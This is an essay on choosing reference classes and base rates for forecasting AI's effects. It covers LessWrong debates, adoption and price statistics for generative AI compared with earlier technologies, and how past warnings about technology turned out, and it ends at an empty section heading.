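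Many members of LessWrong expected a technological singularity, in which self-improving AI would rapidly transform the world. In 2010 a user called taw objected that this was one more belief in the coming of a new world, and that none of the huge number of such beliefs had come true. taw grouped cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, with everything else that had promised eternal or very long life, and said that none of those promises had come true either. taw invited readers to find a class in which these ideas did well, but doubted that they could.

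Some readers replied to taw that farming and industry had each created a new world. One suggested the class of shocking things that people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines and turning one element into another. Another classed cryonics with techniques for reversing what had once counted as death, such as heart transplants and CPR. Somebody else put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero.

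The readers who replied to taw by citing farming and industry confused the base rate of new worlds with the base rate taw was using, which counted predictions of new worlds. Every prediction could have been wrong even though the world changed completely several times, because nobody may have predicted those changes. taw's count helps in judging how far to trust someone who predicts a transformation, but the readers' count is a better starting point for estimating how often transformations happen.

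taw also gave no list of cases, so nobody could check the zero. One reader asked for a proper dataset of old long-range technology forecasts and their outcomes. Luu's survey of futurists later supplied a small one.

People on the forum LessWrong called it "reference class tennis" when each side answered one reference class with another that gave the opposite result. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and warned early about the dangers of self-improving AI, that there are unlimited possible classes and "everyone has a different one".

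### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied to taw by revisiting the experiments that had established the outside view's reputation. In one, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, as they had with previous essays.

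According to *The Outside View isn't magic*, past cases can correct two separate planning errors, leaving something out and being too optimistic. People tend to correct omissions with practice, but they stay too optimistic.

Yudkowsky accepted using the record of past essays to make predictions about a new one. He compared it to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. The comparison works because the new essay is about as similar to the old essays as they are to one another. Self-improving AI does not meet this condition, because it differs from the invention of farming at least as much as farming differs from the evolution of brains.

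Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of choosing a reference class with three forecasts. If one AI suddenly improved itself far beyond all others, as he expected, people would say afterwards that it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, as Hanson expected, they would say it had been like the invention of agriculture. If nothing happened, they would compare the predicted change to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Nobody could know beforehand which comparison would fit. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept the weak, vague predictions that resulted.

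Yudkowsky's condition may be too strict. A commenter pointed to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting political events, which vary much more than student essays do. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had built the models before the events, since a model fitted afterwards proves little. Another LessWrong reader wanted evidence that weak causal predictions do any better than chance.

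*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) gives an example in which extrapolating a trend would have misled a forecaster. For decades, computer chips had carried out successive steps faster and faster, through several changes of design, and someone extending the trend would have expected this to continue. Engineers who understood the chips' energy use and heat could foresee trouble around 2005, and the trend broke in 2004.

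A researcher working for Muehlhauser then read the industry's old forecasts and found their success less impressive. The industry had warned that an obstacle might stop manufacturers' progress between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. Until 2005, the reports also gave figures for future speeds that proved much too high, although the industry called these targets. The engineers had understood the obstacle but did not know whether they would overcome it.

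### Hanson's defence of tested categories

Years earlier, Hanson (2005) had rejected Yudkowsky's condition in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, arguing that people can usefully compare cases that are much less alike. He also suggested a reference class for Yudkowsky's position, namely predictions about events that the predictor had called unprecedented.

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how to decide what belongs in a reference class. Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* contrasts predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates because other people drank it and died with predicting it from knowledge of how the poison disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who groups brains, farming, industry and AI together must already have some causal theory about what makes them alike, so the supposed outside view depends on an unexamined inside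 view.

Hanson replied that his categories came from research on economic growth, in which thousands of people had tested them over decades. He didn't claim that only one comparison was correct. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson prefers categories that "a substantial intellectual community working on related problems" has found useful. New concepts are easy to invent, so he wants people to show that a concept works on familiar problems before they apply it to the distant future.

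Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that progress speeds up when something changes the process that produces improvements, as sex changed evolution and science changed human thought. Hanson tested this theory against the past. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two involved such a change. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but he thought it more plausible that farming had led to writing than the reverse. Yudkowsky answered that it hadn't occurred to him to derive such predictions from his theory, partly because the history seemed much more complicated.

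Hanson's argument was the stronger one in this exchange. An untested causal theory can be as flexible as a freely chosen reference class, and switching from one to the other doesn't make a forecast more reliable. But his standard doesn't fully support his own forecast. Economists have tested their ideas about growth mainly on industrial economies, where they have plenty of data. Those tests are weak evidence for an extrapolation from three much older and larger accelerations, even if it uses the same concepts.

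### Kokotajlo's objection to the term

Daniel Kokotajlo once encouraged people to use the outside view more. He had written a long summary of the research on "superforecasters", the people who did best in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Two years later, in 2021, he proposed dropping the term, because people he talked to were using it for all sorts of things:

- extending a trend;
- averaging the results of several methods;
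- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom;
- moving an estimate to allow for a suspected bias;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction.

Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. He listed the things people called the outside view and the things they called the inside view, and one well-known model of when powerful AI will arrive was on both lists. His main worry was that the term makes claims sound better supported than they are. Experiments support counting how similar cases turned out, but they don't show that strange-sounding ideas are false. Somebody who says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may only mean that it sounds strange, while listeners assume there is research behind the claim. Kokotajlo would have people name the method they used.

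The best reply came from a commenter who thought most items on the list do share a method, which is to rely on how similar claims or trends have turned out, without a causal model of the subject. The commenter gave an example in which this would have helped. Some people had argued that human-level AI should arrive once computers matched the processing power of the human brain, because AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers matched an insect's brain. They would have been more careful if they had known that researchers were already announcing insect-level AI around 1990.

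That example looks weaker now than it did in 2021. The argument from insects may have been poor, but its conclusion that very capable systems might come soon has held up better than the caution would suggest, because AI has advanced quickly since then.

Yudkowsky doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, because people would just describe whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. That is a risk, but the narrower term at least makes it easier for a listener to ask which cases the speaker counted. Muehlhauser had proposed the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

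### Barnett's objection to analogies

Kokotajlo wanted people to say "analogy" when the cases are few or the similarity is loose. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2024 that most analogies about AI risk do more harm than good, even when they are called analogies. He accepts using them to explain ideas but objects when listeners take the explanation as evidence.

One of Barnett's examples compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still attack its owner as an adult. The comparison shows that an AI could seem friendly and be dangerous. But someone could also compare the AI to a golden retriever, and Barnett sees no good reason to prefer the chimpanzee as a guide to what AI will probably be like. Similarly, people who expect AI to develop unintended goals often compare its training to human evolution, when they could compare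 it to what one person learns in a lifetime. Barnett wants detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. If people do use past cases to set a base rate, he wants them to search for all the relevant ones, including those that don't support their conclusion.

Nobody can examine future AI systems. In Barnett's own picture, which he says is not an argument, people train AIs on human data, select them for helpfulness and gradually absorb them into society under increasing regulation. He calls this a relatively simple extension of existing trends. One critic replied that Barnett is still reasoning by analogy, only less directly, because he has no explicit model of how the trends will continue. When an analogy is stated openly, other people can at least see what they would have to dispute.

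This is a fair defence of using analogies in conversation, but it doesn't help anyone estimate a probability, because there is no count of how often AI systems have turned out like chimpanzees or like retrievers.

### Four tests for a class

These disputes suggest four tests for a class that someone wants to use as the source of a base rate:

- *Fixed membership*: the forecaster decides which cases belong before checking how they turned out.
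- *Similar causes*: the cases share with AI the features that produced the outcome.
- *Enough cases*: there are enough of them, and they are independent enough, to measure a rate.
- *Stable boundary*: adding or removing a few borderline cases changes the result only a little.

Forecasters can easily fail the test of fixed membership without noticing. Economists usually call a technology general-purpose after it has spread through the economy. If a forecaster asks what share of general-purpose technologies spread that widely, the answer is bound to be close to 100 percent. Goldfarb and Kirsch avoided this problem in their study of bubbles by starting from innovations that other economists had listed for a different purpose.

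Past cases should share causes with the new one, because a long run of failures can end once its cause disappears. Every attempt at powered flight before the Wright brothers had failed, but engines had been getting lighter, so the earlier failures were a poor guide to the next attempt. Perpetual motion machines have always failed too, but physics explains why, and that explanation is a much better reason than the past failures to expect the next one to fail.

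A small reference class leaves the true rate uncertain even when every case had the same outcome. Suppose thirty people independently predicted a new world and all were wrong. If such predictions came true 9.5 percent of the time, thirty failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so the failures can't rule out a chance of nearly one in ten. Real prophecies are weaker evidence than this, because many of them copied one another. Four cases are weaker still, since even if all four had the same outcome, the true rate of that outcome could be as low as 47 percent by the same standard.

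Small classes usually have unstable boundaries too. One success in ten cases gives a rate of 10 percent, but if a critic adds one borderline success, the rate rises to two in eleven, or 18 percent.

The table applies the tests to four of the classes that people have used for AI.

| Class | Fixed membership | Similar causes | Enough cases | Stable boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taw's predicted new worlds | No list | Doubtful, since many were religious | Many, but not independent | No |
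| Hanson's growth modes | No, he found them by looking for accelerations | Disputed | No, three speed-ups | No, another curve gives very different results |
| General-purpose technologies | Only partly | Plausible for adoption, not for loss of control | No, about four | No, most technologies fit to some degree |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch's innovations | Yes | Plausible for investors' losses | Yes, 58 | Fairly, with some misses among 30 later technologies |

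The class that does best was made to answer a narrow question about investors. For the larger questions about AI, the tests also conflict, because narrowing a class to make the causes more similar leaves fewer cases.

David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record in Tetlock's tournaments, shows in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that a single question can have many plausible reference classes. To estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live, one could start with North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. One could use his family instead, but his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators might be a better class, or dictators of small countries. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and died in an uprising, but Kim is the only member of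 that class.

### Combining several classes

Manheim concludes that people choose a reference class using a model of the world, whether they realise it or not. A demographer, for example, will think of life expectancy, and a political scientist will think of coups. Both know something useful, so he recommends consulting several models.

Muehlhauser described a procedure in which a forecaster weights several reference classes by how relevant each seems, combines their results, and can then adjust the answer for details that none of the classes cover. In his example, a diner in an unfamiliar city combines predictions from online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual taste in food, and might settle on a Thai restaurant. But if the diner has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they should ignore the result and go another day. According to Muehlhauser, the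 best political forecasters that Tetlock studied tended to combine several views in this way.

There is a technical reason to mix the classes instead of betting on one. The standard statistical method for averaging models assumes that exactly one is correct but the forecaster doesn't know which. As evidence builds up, the method puts nearly all the weight on a single model, even if none is right. Muehlhauser links to work by Monteith and colleagues (2011), who got better results by considering mixtures of models. A mixture suits AI, which might spread like electricity and cause accidents like nuclear power.

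But choosing the weights is hard. A reader of Manheim's post pointed out that there are too many possible classes to weigh them all. Twenty companies alone can form more than a million different groups. People therefore weigh only the few classes that come to mind, which depend on their past experience. Another reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve this problem, but did not expect anyone to succeed.

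Manheim himself doubts that weights are the full answer. In August 2020 a share in the carmaker Tesla cost $1,800, but for 90 percent of the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000. No weighting of past prices would have given a sensible forecast. He suggests starting with a model in which share prices move randomly, then using past cases to estimate the size of the movements. Once the model is right, the choice of class matters much less. This works well for shares because economists have a good model of how their prices move, but nobody has a comparably well-tested model of what AI will do to a society.

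### An invented example with three classes

An invented example shows how weighting affects a disagreement. Suppose two people are estimating the chance that AI causes a particular disaster within a fixed period. They agree on three reference classes, which give chances of 2, 10 and 40 percent, and disagree only about how relevant each class is.

| | Class giving 2% | Class giving 10% | Class giving 40% | Combined chance |
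|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's weights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 13.6% |
| Ben's weights | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24.2% |

Anna's estimate is the sum of each chance multiplied by its weight: 0.6 + 5 + 8 = 13.6 percent. Ben's is 0.2 + 4 + 20 = 24.2 percent. Before combining the classes, Anna might have insisted on 10 percent and Ben on 40, so they are now closer together. But they now disagree about the weights instead of which class is right, and the data behind the three base rates can't settle that disagreement.

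The 40 percent class accounts for more than half of Anna's total, although she gives it the smallest weight. Moving 0.1 of weight to it from the 2 percent class would raise her estimate by 3.8 percentage points, while moving the same weight to the 10 percent class would raise it by only 0.8. Most of the discussion should therefore be about whether AI resembles the cases in the 40 percent class.

Equal weights look neutral, but their result depends on how the classes are divided. Weighting the three classes equally would give 17.3 percent. If Ben then split the 40 percent class into two similar classes and weighted all four equally, the answer would rise to 23 percent without any new information. The answer also depends on how the probabilities are combined. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which reduces the influence of the highest figure here.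 With their own weights, Anna would then get 8.7 percent and Ben 18.7.

New evidence can bring Anna's and Ben's estimates closer together, but it has to be strong. Suppose they treat each weight as the probability that the class is the right guide. They then observe something that is twice as likely if the 40 percent class is right as if either of the others is. Anna's estimate rises to 18.0 percent and Ben's to 29.5 percent, slightly further apart than before. If the observation were ten times as likely, their estimates would rise to 30.6 and 37.1 percent.

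Anna and Ben would do best to agree in advance on a question that the classes answer differently and that new evidence could soon help settle. For example, if one class implies that firms will need decades to reorganise around AI and another implies a few years, Anna and Ben can watch how quickly firms reorganise.

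## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

People who compare AI with electricity expect it to take decades to change the economy, while many who think AI is a different kind of technology expect it to take a few years. Economists can already measure some of the facts in dispute. Since 2024, a team of three has surveyed Americans about AI using nearly the same questions the US government asked about computers forty years earlier.

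### Adoption curves and their starting points

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, borrowed their questions from the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey whose interviewers began asking workers in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 the same thing about generative AI. They ran the survey online, which might attract people who are comfortable with technology, but their figure for ChatGPT use, 29 percent, was close to the 27 percent that the Pew Research Center had found some months earlier in a sample drawn from postal addresses.

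They measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. For the personal computer (PC), this was the IBM PC in August 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT in November 2022. For the internet, they chose April 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic. They picked the dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

The table adds Devine's figures for electricity in American factories, counted from the first factory motors. The AI figures, for late 2024 and spring 2026, come from the team's updated estimates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes on FRED as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

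| Technology | Start | Early share | Later share | Average rise per year between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (share of factory power) | 1883 | just under 5% after 16 years | 55% after 36 years | 2.5 points |
| PCs (share of adults) | 1981 | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years | 2.6 points |
| Internet (share of people) | 1995 | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years | 8 points |
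| Generative AI (share of adults) | 2022 | 46% after 2 years | 62% after 3.5 years | about 10 points |

On these dates, AI is well ahead. It took half as long as the internet to reach about 60 percent of people.

Other starting years change the gaps and sometimes the order. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977, and starting there makes PCs look four years slower. Starting AI in November 2021, when OpenAI made its GPT-3 model generally available, makes AI look a year slower but still faster than the internet. The two would be level only if AI started in about the middle of 2019, before there was anything like a mass-market product. Starting AI in 1956, when AI research began, would make it the slowest of the four, but the other technologies would then have to be dated from their early research as well.

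The comparison with PCs at work is closer. Bick and colleagues first found that 27 percent of workers used AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release, and that 25 percent had used computers three years after the IBM PC's. They described the two as spreading equally fast, and dating AI's start to 2021 would have made the figures almost exactly equal at three years. The team later raised its estimates for 2024, and the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that AI spread faster at work too.

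The last column of the table avoids the problem, because the average rise between two dates doesn't depend on when the technology began. AI still ranks first, but only slightly ahead of the internet. The rates cover different parts of each curve, and adoption usually slows as fewer people are left to join, so AI's lead is a little more impressive than it looks.

AI's record pace of adoption may not make it different in kind from earlier technologies. *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), written for a technology industry association, reports that each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before. If so, a forecaster who classed AI with electricity and computers should have expected it to set a record. But the trend is less regular than Wagener suggests, since Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computers spread through American firms more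 slowly than electricity had.

### Users, hours, firms and output

A person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe and a programmer who uses one all day both count as users, so adoption curves are a poor guide to how much work AI does. Four measures give quite different impressions.

| Measure (United States) | 2024 | Latest | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% (spring 2026) | Fast spread |
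| Work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% (spring 2026) | Slow change so far |
| Firms that use AI | 5.4%, on a narrower question | about 18% (end of 2025) | Neither clearly |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% (spring 2026) | Slow change so far |

*Users.* The 62 percent includes everyone who says they use AI for any purpose. Use is more common outside work (55 percent of adults, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*) than at work (45 percent of workers). In a Gallup poll of February 2026, half of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28 percent did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).

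According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, by spring 2026, 39 percent of workers had used AI for work in the previous week, and people used it during 6.3 percent of all work hours. If those people worked average hours, they used AI for about six and a half hours of a forty-hour week.

The share of work hours is also the fairest figure to compare with electricity's, because Devine measured the share of factory power that was electric, and a factory with one small motor would have added little to it. Electricity took sixteen years after the first factory motors to reach nearly 5 percent, so AI looks several times faster. But Jovanovic and Rousseau date electricity's arrival in industry to 1894, and from then it took only five years, not much longer than AI. Electricity's share then rose by an average of 2.5 points a year for two decades. AI's share of work hours has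 been rising by about 1.4 points a year, so its growth will have to speed up to match electricity's. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because the hours include those of truck drivers and other workers whom today's chatbots can barely help, while Devine counted only factories.

AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on a survey in which nearly 14,000 workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupations and reported which ones they did and which they used AI for. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among workers who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The highest share is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

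*Firms.* The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements now counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025. That figure doesn't show how many firms use AI in production, but the rate measured by the old question grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, from a low base.

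The wording of survey questions can change which region appears to use more AI. Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show less. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes much of this discrepancy to the broader question asked of European firms.

Workers report using AI at much higher rates than firms do. One reason is that employees often start without telling anyone. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of Box, who saw office workers adopt online storage this way in the early 2010s, a couple of years before their IT departments were involved. A company may therefore have many AI users without having reorganised its work, just as factories first installed electric motors without reorganising production.

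*Output.* Nobody has measured AI's effect on national output directly. The 2.2 percent of hours saved is workers' own estimate, and they may have spent the time on something other than more work. Bick and colleagues used a standard economic model to estimate that savings of 1.4 percent in 2024 could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2 percent could raise it by about 1.7 percent, spread over three and a half years. That gain would be useful but easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of productivity.

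Executives in a survey backed by the Federal Reserve expected only modest gains from AI, forecasting that it would raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that firms in the bank's district were more positive and said AI was helping them produce more with their existing staff.

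### Free access and shallow use

Sceptics have a good reason to discount the adoption curves. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that two technologies can have equal numbers of users without bringing equal benefits. A family that bought a computer in 1984 spent a lot of money, so it presumably expected to get a lot out of it. Trying ChatGPT is free and needs no new wires or equipment, because people use it on a phone or laptop they already own.

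Their own figures support this, since in the first results AI's lead over the computer was largest where the user's costs had fallen most. Outside work, 34 percent of adults used AI after two years, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home after three. The two were nearly level at work, where employers had paid for the computers.

The reply is that expensive equipment helped hold back earlier technologies. Factory owners put off electrification because their steam engines still worked. If people can adopt AI without replacing equipment, it really will spread faster, and the adoption curves correctly show this. Cheap access also lets people find uses that no manager would have planned. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI for their jobs, about twice the share researchers predicted from the tasks involved.

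Both arguments can be right, because free access lets people start using AI without paying, but they still have to learn how to use it and may still need permission. The St. Louis Fed found that only 17 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although predictions based on their tasks suggested 61 percent. Their work involves private records, and mistakes could be serious. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that caution slows adoption where errors have serious consequences.

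People who use AI lightly could still come to use it more as they learn. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, even when their work is similar. If experience is the cause, total hours of use will keep rising after the number of users levels off. But the early users may have been keener from the start, in which case later users may not come to use AI as much. Researchers could test which explanation is right by surveying the same people repeatedly.

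### Epoch AI's comparison of prices

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the number of users has grown. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a study by the research group Epoch AI of the "price of thought", the cost of getting an AI to reach a given test score. For five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates.

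In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini could answer 75 percent of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the tests, the price of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye compare this with four other technologies. The right-hand column below is calculated from their multiples, assuming those multiples are ratios of exponential rates of decline.

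| Technology | How many times faster AI's price fell | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing power | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 5% |

The price of AI that achieves a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, by 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, some of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

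A reader, Nils Lehr, asked whether investors were subsidising the low prices. They probably were to some extent, but subsidies can't explain much of the trend. Selling AI at half its cost makes it look twice as cheap as it is, but lowers the price only once. Subsidies would have to grow enormously every year to produce a 13-fold annual fall.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers fell by about 52 percent a year. Zhu's estimate seems to be lower than Epoch AI's mainly because Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score, whereas Zhu tracked the whole market, where many buyers pay for better or more familiar models. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer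 models reason at greater length and buyers pay for every word.

Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly affected the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated yearly rate of decline by two thirds. Epoch AI's figure also relies on tests, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating it as exact. Even a halving every year is a faster decline than the table shows for computing power.

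AI therefore differs from electricity on price, which supports the view that AI's capabilities will improve unusually fast. Price is a much weaker guide to how fast AI will change the economy, since computers spread slowly even as they kept getting cheaper. Many people also use free chatbots, whose price can't fall any further.

### Where experts rank AI among technologies

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who regularly answer questions about AI's future. Narayanan and Tetlock are among the paper's co-authors.

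The organisers asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes like the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages from April and May 2026:

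| Group | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | about 34% | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

Electricity's level is the most common single answer, but the experts think AI is just as likely to be more important than electricity. Their answers had changed little since summer 2025, when they gave level 9 or above a 32 percent chance (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The superforecasters' answers changed more, with the most common one moving from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

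Even the answer that AI will be "like electricity" by 2040 implies a faster change than electricity brought. The year 2040 is eighteen years after ChatGPT's release, while electricity supplied only a small share of factory power eighteen years after the first electric motors were used in factories.

These are opinions, and they partly depend on the comparisons they are supposed to test. In another survey, economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but expected no major break in economic trends. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), one explanation was the long delay before steam, electricity and computers had their full effect. Using such forecasts as evidence that AI will be like electricity is therefore partly circular.

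### Measurements that would separate the positions

Both sides expect nearly everyone to use AI eventually, so the number of users will soon be of little help in deciding between them. The share of work hours in which people use AI is more useful. The median expert on the panel expects it to reach 18 percent in America by 2030. By the middle of that year, it will be only 11 or 12 percent if it keeps rising by the same amount each year, or between 17 and 20 percent if it keeps growing by the same proportion. A figure well above 20 percent would be hard to reconcile with decades of gradual change, especially if most workers were also using AI for their main tasks.

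Economists could also compare productivity at firms that reorganised their work around AI and at similar firms that only gave employees access to it. The electricity comparison implies that most of the gains will go to the firms that reorganised, so large gains at the other firms would be evidence against the comparison. To track this over time, the Census Bureau would have to keep its question unchanged and ask firms what they have reorganised.

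It will take longer to learn whether AI is more like Baily and colleagues' light bulb or their dynamo, because the two would look alike until adoption levelled off.

None of these figures would settle whether AI is about to improve itself at an increasing rate, because Alexander's forecast doesn't depend on wide adoption. The price data are more relevant, because if AI were speeding up its own development, the price of a given score should fall at an increasing rate. Epoch AI's rougher evidence suggests that the rate has been about the same since late 2021. If it clearly rose above 13-fold a year, on tests whose questions had not leaked, that would be some of the first public evidence of the acceleration Alexander expects.

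## How often warnings about technology prove right

Rapid adoption could bring AI's harms sooner, but it doesn't show how serious they will be. To judge that, people often look at how earlier warnings turned out. A *warning* here is a dated public claim, made before anyone knew the outcome, that a technology would cause a stated harm. If nearly all such claims had been wrong, that would be a reason to doubt those about AI.

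The Pessimists Archive, a podcast and newsletter, collects old warnings about things people now take for granted. Its host, Jason Feifer (2018), accepted in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* that today's fears might be justified. But after years of reading old ones, he concluded that the impact of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted".

In 1906, the composer John Philip Sousa worried that children raised with phonographs would turn into "human phonographs" without souls. Nineteenth-century doctors warned that novels could drive women insane and that cycling could displace the womb. Feifer thinks people keep making such mistakes because they expect new things to destroy whatever they affect and mistake changes in habits for losses. Some also have a business to protect. When umbrellas appeared in England, the drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who earned the most when it rained,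 called umbrellas effeminate.

People now use the collection in arguments about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen cites it in his essay "AI Will Save the World", and the computer scientist Andrew Ng has wondered whether it will one day feature today's statements about human extinction. The Strategy Unit's *We’ve Been Here Before* (2026) uses a clipping from the collection to reassure readers who complain that AI produces "slop". In the clipping, a 1980s education journal asked whether students with Macintosh computers were handing in work that looked polished but read poorly.

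### The argument from coffee

Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a list of groundless fears is useful only if we know that false alarms are more common than *missed alarms*, real harms that occurred because early warnings were absent or ignored. He is responding to a standard argument that AI will be harmless because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless. He points out that people have also worried too little about things that did great damage, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown false alarms to be more common, and suspects that it may be impossible to show.

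The weight an example deserves also depends on how it was chosen. If the fear of coffee had been drawn at random from all past fears, its groundlessness would be very slight evidence against the next fear. It would be no evidence if an advocate had picked it after searching for a groundless fear, because everybody already knew that at least one existed.

Alexander then noticed that he had admired an argument with the same flaw. To warn against ruling out superintelligence, the AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. But people have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Russell's example refutes only the claim that superintelligence is certain not to happen, which few people make, and it doesn't show how likely superintelligence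 is.

Even coffee is a doubtful example. *Coffee*, an episode of Feifer's podcast, describes a fear that recurred over five centuries that coffee ruins people's health. By the 1980s researchers had linked it to more than 100 diseases and disorders. Peter Martin, who founded an institute for coffee studies after the coffee industry approached him, says the earlier studies had not accounted for coffee drinkers also being more likely to smoke and drink alcohol.

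The other fear was political and, unlike the doctors' warnings, proved partly right. Charles II of England announced a ban on coffee houses in 1675, when people were gathering in them to read and discuss the news, but withdrew it about ten days later. Feifer's guest, the coffee historian Mark Pendergrast, says that people planned many revolutions in coffee houses, including the French and American ones.

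In the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 made the same observation about other warnings that people now mock. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make educated people worse at reciting epic poems from memory. algon33 also claims, without giving evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. algon33 thinks the benefits were worth it, but adds that those who gave the warnings might disagree, because they valued things that few people now miss.

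The Pessimists Archive tends to confuse whether a predicted change happened with whether it was bad overall. Feifer mentions a Princeton dean who complained in the 1920s that cars were eroding morals because young people could now drive somewhere other than church on Sundays. Cars did have that effect, and hardly anyone minds. Car crashes, which the dean was not complaining about, have killed millions of people.

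algon33 picked examples by hand too, as the blogger titotal, who also wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out in reply. Plenty of mocked predictions really were wrong, such as the one that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead players to satanism. titotal wanted somebody to collect an unbiased set of cases.

### Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases

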